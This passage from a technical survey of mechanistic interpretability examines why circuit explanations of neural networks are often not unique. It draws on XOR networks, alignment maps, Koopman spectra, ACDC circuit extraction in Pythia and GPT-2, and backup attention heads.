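$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

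The network computes XOR, and removing any connection makes at least one answer wrong, so the only perfect circuit is the whole network. This circuit has two interpretations, both consistent on all four inputs. If h₁ counts as true at 1 or above and h₂ at 3 or above, then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is "h₁ and not h₂". If h₁ counts as true at 2 or above and h₂ at 1 or above, then h₁ computes AND, h₂ computes OR, and the output is "h₂ and not h₁".

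Interventions can decide between them. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we replace h₁ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3·2 − 2·1 = 4, which is true. In the first interpretation, OR is still true and AND is still false, so it correctly predicts "true". In the second, AND and OR are now both true, as they are when both inputs are 1 and the answer is false. Any output gate that gives the right answer for those inputs therefore wrongly predicts "false" here. The first interpretation passes all such tests, for both neurons and every pair of inputs.

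The ambiguity returns if we add redundancy by splitting h₁ into two identical neurons, each with a weight of 1.5 in the output. We can then assign the variable OR in the same formula to either copy, and both assignments have an IIA of 1. For example, if the inputs are 0 and 1 and we set just one copy to 0, the output is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is false, as it would be if OR had become false.

### Counts in trained networks

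Méloux and colleagues first searched an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 explanations. For the other strategy they tried just two formulas by hand. Both fitted, with 159 perfect alignments between them. (They count only "minimal" alignments, a filter that removes some near-duplicates.)

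These totals include many explanations that hardly differ. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its 59 perfect circuits. In half of them, one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are true) and another is a NOR gate (true if neither is). In the other half, the two are swapped, as in the worked example. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of thresholds. Those with the same thresholds differ only in how a gate would respond to input combinations that never occur, such as NAND being false while NOR is true.

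The alignments for this network are similarly repetitive. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fit the network, with 12 alignments in total. The four formulas form two pairs, and those in each pair differ only in that some variables have "true" and "false" exchanged. Counting each pair as one formula leaves six alignments. These differ in location because two neurons in the first layer can each supply the OR, like the two copies above. So the raw counts exaggerate the variety of explanations, although more than one remains after this pruning.

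The counts rise steeply with size. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and varied the number of neurons per hidden layer.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Connections | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. The figures for circuits are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

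Some changes to training reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the gates a network had to compute at once increased from one to four, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons. Adding more gates made no significant difference. Noise in the training inputs nearly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fit. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not depend on training.

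One experiment used a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could not search the whole network exhaustively, so they searched its last layers, which had only three neurons each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the network has at least that many.

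### From logic gates to n-gram models

These numbers do not apply directly to transformers that compute n-gram models. XOR has only four inputs that could rule out an explanation. A 4-gram model over two symbols has eight histories, which can occur at any position in strings of any length. More inputs rule out more explanations, but larger networks also have more candidate explanations, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

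The criteria also require only that the output be on the correct side of a threshold. In the worked example, the patched output was 4, although y is always 0 or 1 on ordinary inputs. If the numbers had to match exactly, as they do for weak equivalence, the interpretation that passed the intervention tests would fail too. It would be better to describe h₁ as a count of the inputs that are 1, without using gates. The patches on the 4-gram networks were a stricter test because they compared exact probabilities.

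Perceptrons also have no positions, so they allow no equivalent of the patches at position 4 that distinguished the copying network from its direct counterpart. But transformers can have redundant heads, which cause the same problem as the two copies of h₁.

Makou and colleagues report similar ambiguity at larger scale, in pretrained Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common mainly when a language model has low confidence in its answer.

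### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If two explanations both predict what the network does and let people control it, it may not matter which one is "true". Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different entities but make the same predictions.

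The comparison works for some kinds of ambiguity but not for others. If two neurons are exact copies, it makes little difference which one an explanation names, as long as nobody concludes that the other is idle. But the two interpretations of h₁ and h₂ make opposite predictions about an intervention, so someone who relied on the wrong one to edit the network would get the wrong result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) supports this worry for circuits, because it tested whether the alternative circuits it found were functionally interchangeable, and they were not.

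Those who want a unique explanation can add criteria, such as simplicity. In these experiments, however, choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to combine several kinds of evidence, as Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the worked example, two interpretations met the consistency criterion, and adding interventions ruled out one of them. For the two copies of h₁, also patching both at once would reveal that they share the work. But nobody has proved that any such combination always leaves a single explanation.

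### Which mappings to allow

The searches above assign variables to whole neurons. In larger networks, information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers convert the activations h into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They then replace some of the new coordinates with their values from another run and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search finds φ by gradient descent, training it to make the patched network behave like the proposed algorithm. If this succeeds, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler causal model whose responses to interventions match the network's.

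Usually φ is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
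- Some activations in each layer lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

In the proof, the activations then identify the input, so φ can work like a lookup table. The algorithm is in φ rather than the network, because φ can recover which inputs the coordinates came from, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and return activations that produce that output.

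Their experiments suggest that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. With a flexible φ, the proposed algorithm aligned almost perfectly with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, and even before it, when the model could not do the task. With rotations, the alignment improved at roughly the same rate as the model's ability to do the task.

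The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that φ had not seen in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, but we still need an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, though they aren't guaranteed to be correct.

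Linear maps can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of adding two-digit numbers. Let d be 1 if the ones digits add up to at least 10, so that there is a carry, and 0 otherwise. Let s be another quantity in the network that raises the answer by 10 whenever it increases by 1. Suppose the network never uses d to set s. In simplified form, the misleading map replaces the coordinates (d, s) with (d, s − d). Now we take the first coordinate from a source run, keep the second from the base run and convert back. The new value of s is

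$$s' = s_{\text{base}} + d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{base}}.$$

If the base has a carry and the source does not, the answer falls by 10. An algorithm with a carry variable predicts this drop, but the connection between d and s comes from the map, not the network.

Sutter and colleagues found such a map in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, after rotations alone had failed to locate the carry. It was a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Removing those coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on them, but it isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model could have compensated. A similar map also made the carry appear to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

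The patching tests on the 4-gram networks avoid this problem because they use no learned map, but they depend on knowing which components to patch.

Some changes of coordinates are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that the coordinates are already divided into blocks, with one concept per block, like the slots of the n-gram networks. They show that every causal abstraction built on these blocks survives if we recode each block separately and invertibly, or move its coordinates elsewhere and keep track of where they went. Any other invertible change breaks at least one abstraction.

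For example, we could store $x_{\text{old}}$ XOR $x_{\text{mid}}$ in place of $x_{\text{old}}$ and leave $x_{\text{mid}}$ as it is, without losing any information. But to set the oldest symbol to a, we would then have to copy the current value of $x_{\text{mid}}$ into the first coordinate, instead of setting that coordinate to a fixed value. The theorem limits the ambiguity once the blocks are known, but it does not determine which division into blocks is correct.

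### A unique spectrum

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, take a different approach and look for a property of the network that has only one correct value, even if it is not a circuit. They treat the layers as steps in time. At a fixed position, let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream before layer ℓ and $u_\ell$ what attention adds to it in that layer. They then choose a dictionary Ψ, a list of N functions of the residual stream, such that

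$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) = A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell.$$

The layer is non-linear, but its effect on Ψ is linear. This is called a Koopman representation. Dhor and Chen prove that the spectrum of A, the set of its eigenvalues, is unique. An eigenvalue λ is a number for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = λv, so the layer multiplies a component in the direction of v by λ.

Writing the same dictionary in different coordinates, as TΨ instead of Ψ for an invertible matrix T, changes A to TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues can also be estimated from M samples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and only their order is ambiguous.

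The most demanding assumption is that the dictionary is closed, meaning that after one layer, each of its functions must again be a linear combination of functions in the dictionary, apart from attention's contribution. Real dictionaries are only approximately closed, which causes an error that more data cannot remove. The theorem also requires that attention's contribution varies in every direction and is uncorrelated with the dictionary, that extreme values are rare, and that A has a full set of eigenvectors. The original version also requires the eigenvalues to be clearly separated, but Dhor and Chen show that this is necessary only for identifying the eigenvectors.

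Even then, the spectrum is unique only for a given dictionary and way of treating attention. The equation treats $u_\ell$ as an outside influence, although the network partly computes it from $x_\ell$. When Dhor and Chen corrected for this dependence in three pretrained models, the eigenvalues changed by 5 to 9 times the difference between estimates from two halves of the data.

For n-gram networks, this treatment of attention leaves out where $u_\ell$ comes from, which is the only difference between the copying network and its direct two-layer counterpart. Because the two networks have the same residual streams, their values of $x_\ell$, $u_\ell$ and $x_{\ell+1}$ are identical, and the method must return the same A for both, whatever the dictionary.

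The spectrum thus does not explain the algorithm. Dhor and Chen call it a "fingerprint" of the model, "not a legible decomposition". They tested it in GPT-2 small on the same kind of name-completion task as above. Removing the eight most relevant eigenvector directions reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 25 percent, whereas removing eight principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, reduced it by 60 percent. Which directions ranked as most relevant also depended on the data sampled. When they selected the top 16 from separate samples, the median agreement between the selections was only 0.29, where 1 means identical.

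The estimates converged as the samples grew, but they matched the predicted rate only in Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest of the three models. To use the spectrum as a fingerprint, Dhor and Chen proposed calling two models different if their spectra differ by more than the sampling error. But this rule also classified two training runs of the same architecture as different when only their random seeds differed. They attribute this to a mismatch between the dictionaries fitted to the two runs, which more data does not reduce.

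## Circuit measurements in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has too many possible circuits to test them all. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, by a common way of counting them, and any subset of these could be a circuit. Researchers instead extract circuits with an algorithm and compare the results. Two large comparisons from 2026 had conflicting results on whether the different circuits extracted are interchangeable. A third study made exhaustive search possible by limiting it to groups of 12 neurons.

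### Extracting 75 circuits for a copying task

Makou and colleagues asked whether models process rare and common words with different circuits. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target word next. The words in a prompt all come from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, from a mix of the bands that roughly matches training text. With three separate samples of words for each of the five conditions, the five models gave 75 circuits.

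The extraction algorithm was ACDC, which starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It tests each connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated five. If C is the set of connections still in the circuit, ACDC removes connection e for good when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C}) < \tau,$$

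that is, when the removal moves the output further from the full model's by less than a threshold τ. (The paper's formula leaves out the second term. But the finished circuits have divergences more than 100 times as large as τ, so the threshold must apply to the increase.)

The order of ACDC's tests affects which circuit it finds, because each test depends on what ACDC has already removed. In the 4-gram network with the redundant head, when ablation sets a signal to zero, ACDC removes whichever of heads 2 and 3 it tests first and then has to keep the other. Order also matters in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 were common to all of them.

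### Different connections, similar accuracy

The circuits for different frequency bands looked different. Makou and colleagues compared each pair of circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. In the table, the strict core is the set of connections that ACDC selected in all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Strict core's share of circuit accuracy |
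|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

Circuits from different conditions overlap less than circuits from the same condition. The difference is statistically reliable in every model, but small compared with the extraction noise. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections recurred in all three extractions for the same condition. Some of this noise may come from limited data, because memory limits meant that ACDC was run on only 64 prompts in the largest model, compared with 256 in the smallest.

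The transfer test runs a circuit on prompts from conditions other than its own. If rare words had a circuit of their own, it should do clearly worse on common words. On average, the circuits lost only one to three percentage points. But in the 1.4B model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on the two more common ones, compared with 72 percent in the other direction. This is probably because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

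Makou and colleagues also added a circuit's remaining connections to the strict core and measured how much the accuracy rose. The gain on other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the circuit's own condition. They describe the added connections as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that they added everything outside the core. If so, this test repeats the transfer test with the core's accuracy subtracted and does not provide independent evidence.

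The strict core performs poorly as a circuit in the larger models. A looser core, made up of connections selected in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99 percent of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70M. This looser core differs slightly between conditions because each condition's version contains only connections from that condition's circuit. In the 1.4B model, pairs of these versions have an average overlap of 0.66, nearly twice that of the full circuits.

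So the extra connections seem to be alternatives to one another. ACDC has to keep some of them, and which ones it keeps depends on small differences between prompts. A second method, EAP-IG, selected largely different connections, and its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own conditions.

Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target in at least 94 percent of cases. But they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in the network (layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, for example). The model may have already computed the answer by then, so the test adds less than it seems to.

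### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

To check whether a transfer test can detect a difference, Makou and colleagues built a case in which one exists. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the network must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a memorized table.

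Seven networks learned both rules. In six, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not the memorized table, while removing the feed-forward networks in those layers damaged the table but not copying. The experimenters therefore knew before extracting any circuits that the two rules used different components in these six networks.

In all six networks, the extraction and transfer tests detected the difference. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect a complete separation between mechanisms, but little evidence that it can detect weaker or partial specialization in a large model.

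Statistical power is the main limit on detecting small differences. The tests had an 80 percent chance of detecting an own-condition advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These thresholds are approximate because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they share circuits and data.

The tests detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to corrupted prompts, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation also reduces the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits to almost nothing, so an advantage could hardly show up there. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these three models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be statistically significant. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against separate circuits for rare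 and common words than against slight specialization.

A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". The circuits again differed in their connections and transferred well. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so this part of the copying result does not seem to generalize.

### Connections or components

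A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the algorithm selected at least one of them. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

For the strict core, the choice between edge-level and source-level evaluation changes accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy is about 12 percent at edge level and 97 percent at source level. A head in a large model can send signals to hundreds of later components. If the core contains one of these connections, source-level evaluation restores all the others, including many that ACDC removed.

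This matters for identifying a mechanism. For example, the circuits of the 4-gram copying network and its direct two-layer counterpart differ in one connection, from layer 1 to layer 2, which only the copying network needs.

Suppose a researcher wrongly assigns the direct network's circuit to the copying network and tests it with the clean input "abba" and the corrupted input "aaab". In an edge-level test, the connection from layer 1 to layer 2 carries the corrupted signal, so the oldest symbol arrives as a, and the mistake shows up as a P(a) of 0.3 instead of 0.7. In a source-level test, layer 1 keeps all its outgoing connections because one of them leads to the read-out, so P(a) is 0.7 and the wrong circuit gets a perfect score.

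### Seven analytic choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* varied the analysis instead of the prompt's wording. Its practical question was whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For that, two competent analysts would have to reach compatible conclusions about the same model.

The experiment used GPT-2 small and the name-completion task described earlier. It varied seven choices: the quantity that the search optimizes, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of a circuit's quality, the threshold that sets its size, the prompt template and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

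The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of its connections. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers. Two circuits picked at random led to different statements 73 percent of the time. Much of this difference is due to circuit size. For circuits of equal size, and statements that mention only the layers, the figure is 27 percent. That is lower than the 38 percent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the search does find something, but two analysts would still often disagree about where in the model the behaviour is located.

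This might not matter if all the circuits did the same thing, as Makou and colleagues' results suggest. *Explanation Multiplicity* therefore checked whether two circuits answer the same individual prompts correctly. They agreed on 60 percent of prompts. To correct for agreement by chance, the study used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Here it was 0.015, and the study concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

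### Why the two studies disagree

| | Makou and colleagues | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | copy a word | choose the right name |
| What varied | word frequency and sample of words | seven analytic choices |
| Search | ACDC, one connection at a time | rankings of connections by gradient-based scores |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
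| Connections per circuit | about 400 to 4,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Circuit accuracy | 80–97% above 70M | from 51% for the smallest to 95% for the largest |
| Overlap | averages of 0.37 to 0.80 | median 0.04 |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78–93% above 70M | 60% |
| Kappa | near 0 within a condition, 0.15–0.27 between conditions | 0.015 |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as a circuit. Almost a third of the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* have only ten connections. Circuits of this size were right about 51 percent of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve, so they cannot be alternative mechanisms for the task. Over half of the 7,561 circuits were also selected with a quality measure that rejected almost nothing. By contrast, nearly all of Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy.

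The search method probably widened the gap, because ranking connections separately can select a set that does not work together as a circuit. When Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to select as many connections as ACDC had kept, the circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the four larger models.

The two papers also use different tests, with Makou and colleagues relying on average accuracy and *Explanation Multiplicity* on individual prompts. Their results are much closer on the measure they share. If two circuits are each right on 92 percent of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 85 percent of prompts, and kappa is 0. Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed at about this rate, and their kappa within a condition was also near zero. Two circuits can therefore be equally accurate but fail on different prompts.

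Even this reading needs caution, because kappa is meaningful only if both circuits were run on the same prompts. On different prompts, it would be near zero even for identical circuits. Makou and colleagues' repeated extractions used fresh prompts, which might explain why, unexpectedly, circuits from the same condition agreed less than circuits from different ones. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the random seed also determined the prompts. Running all circuits on one common test set would show whether they really disagree.

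The task is the least likely explanation, although no experiment has changed only the task. Chen and colleagues also studied name completion in GPT-2. They trained a search to find accurate circuits with few connections and penalized it for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both 100 percent accurate when the rest of the network was set to zero. They shared only 96 connections. So for this model and task too, circuits with very different connections can give the same answers.

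It is less clear whether the intact model uses both circuits. Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46 percent, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, but its remaining connections could not maintain it when the rest of the network was active. A search over tens of thousands of connections can also assemble a working circuit that the model does not normally rely on. Wen and colleagues' theorem about pruning random networks describes an extreme case.

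### Every subset of a group of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The result shows that these neurons as a group affect the answer, but not whether all 18 are necessary or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect.

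The study tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons it chose. It used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final one is Scar. Patching the 12 neurons with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

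The full group was rarely needed to change the answer. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer on its own.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. The study measured confidence as the margin by which the final answer's score before softmax exceeded the intermediate answer's. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. The study describes this finding as exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after some of the data had been examined.

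Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up, as they approximately did in the experiments. Overcoming a margin of 2.9 then takes six neurons, and the 12 can be split into two separate sets of six. A margin of 4.1 takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The number of explanations can therefore change with the margin even if the neurons behave the same way.

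The transfer test showed that these groups of neurons were largely specific to their question, unlike the copying circuits, which worked for words of any frequency. Patching the same neurons for rephrased questions gave almost exactly the same ranking of the subsets. On different two-step questions, their typical effect was only 9 to 18 percent of the margin, compared with over 150 percent on the original question.

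A preliminary experiment on capital cities shows how ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the model's margin for the correct answer by 27 percent, but replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level for every question. The model relied on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular city.

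### Backup components

Earlier work had shown redundancy in language models. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output in a name-completion task, along with eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three main heads lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups compensate.

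One early explanation was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as the only cause by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

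*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. It measured the effect of removing individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found that, for many heads in later layers, other components partly compensated for the loss. The pattern held across model sizes and families.

Zeroing one head can fail to distinguish a backup from a second circuit that is already active. In one version of the 4-gram network, heads 2 and 3 both always fetch the oldest symbol. In another, a later layer fetches it again but passes it on only if slot 3 is empty. Zeroing head 2 after "abba" leaves P(a) at 0.7 in both versions.

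Patching can distinguish the two versions. If we give head 2 its activation from "aaab", slot 3 in the first version contains both an a from head 2 and a b from head 3. Two read-out units become active, and P(a) is about 0.62. In the second version, slot 3 contains only the a. The backup does nothing because the slot is not empty, and P(a) drops to 0.3. Real backups don't follow such a simple rule, and McGrath and colleagues saw compensation even when they used activations from other prompts.

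Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are active during normal operation. Their accuracy tests cannot establish this, because setting everything outside a circuit to zero is itself an ablation and could switch on a backup. Recording what each circuit contributes in the intact model would give more direct evidence.

Backups also explain why some circuits are incomplete. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore ablates each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that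 used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent. The backups thus respond to the loss of the main heads in particular rather than to damage in general. The method requires someone to identify the main heads first.

### From copying to n-gram prediction

The results from Makou and colleagues' main task are the closest of these to n-gram prediction. Name completion also involves repeating a word from the prompt, but the model first has to select the right one of two names. Subject–verb agreement and the two-step questions depend on grammar and stored facts, respectively.

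In all five models, heads that attend to the previous token are overrepresented in the strict core of the copying circuits. Heads with the attention pattern of an induction head are also overrepresented there in the models larger than 70M, and in the 1.4B model all 25 of them are in the strict core. Their weights suggest that they use the output of earlier previous-token heads. This fits the two-layer construction for counting n-grams in the prompt.

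However, the task cannot reveal the order of the n-gram model. The sixteen words in a prompt are all different, so the last word has occurred only once before, immediately before the target. A head therefore gives the right answer whether it matches one word or all five. The task also cannot distinguish exact counting from the partial matches that D'Angelo and colleagues found, because the target is the most likely continuation in both cases.

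None of these studies identifies an n-gram construction inside a pretrained model, either one that stores a table in its weights or one that counts longer histories in the prompt. A modified copying task could provide some of the missing evidence for counting. In this task, the last word of the prefix would also appear elsewhere, after different words and before a different target, so only a model that uses more of the history could reliably choose the right continuation. Patching positions separately could then show whether the earlier words reach the matching head directly or through intermediate positions. ACDC as Makou and colleagues used it cannot show this, because it keeps or removes each connection at all positions at once.
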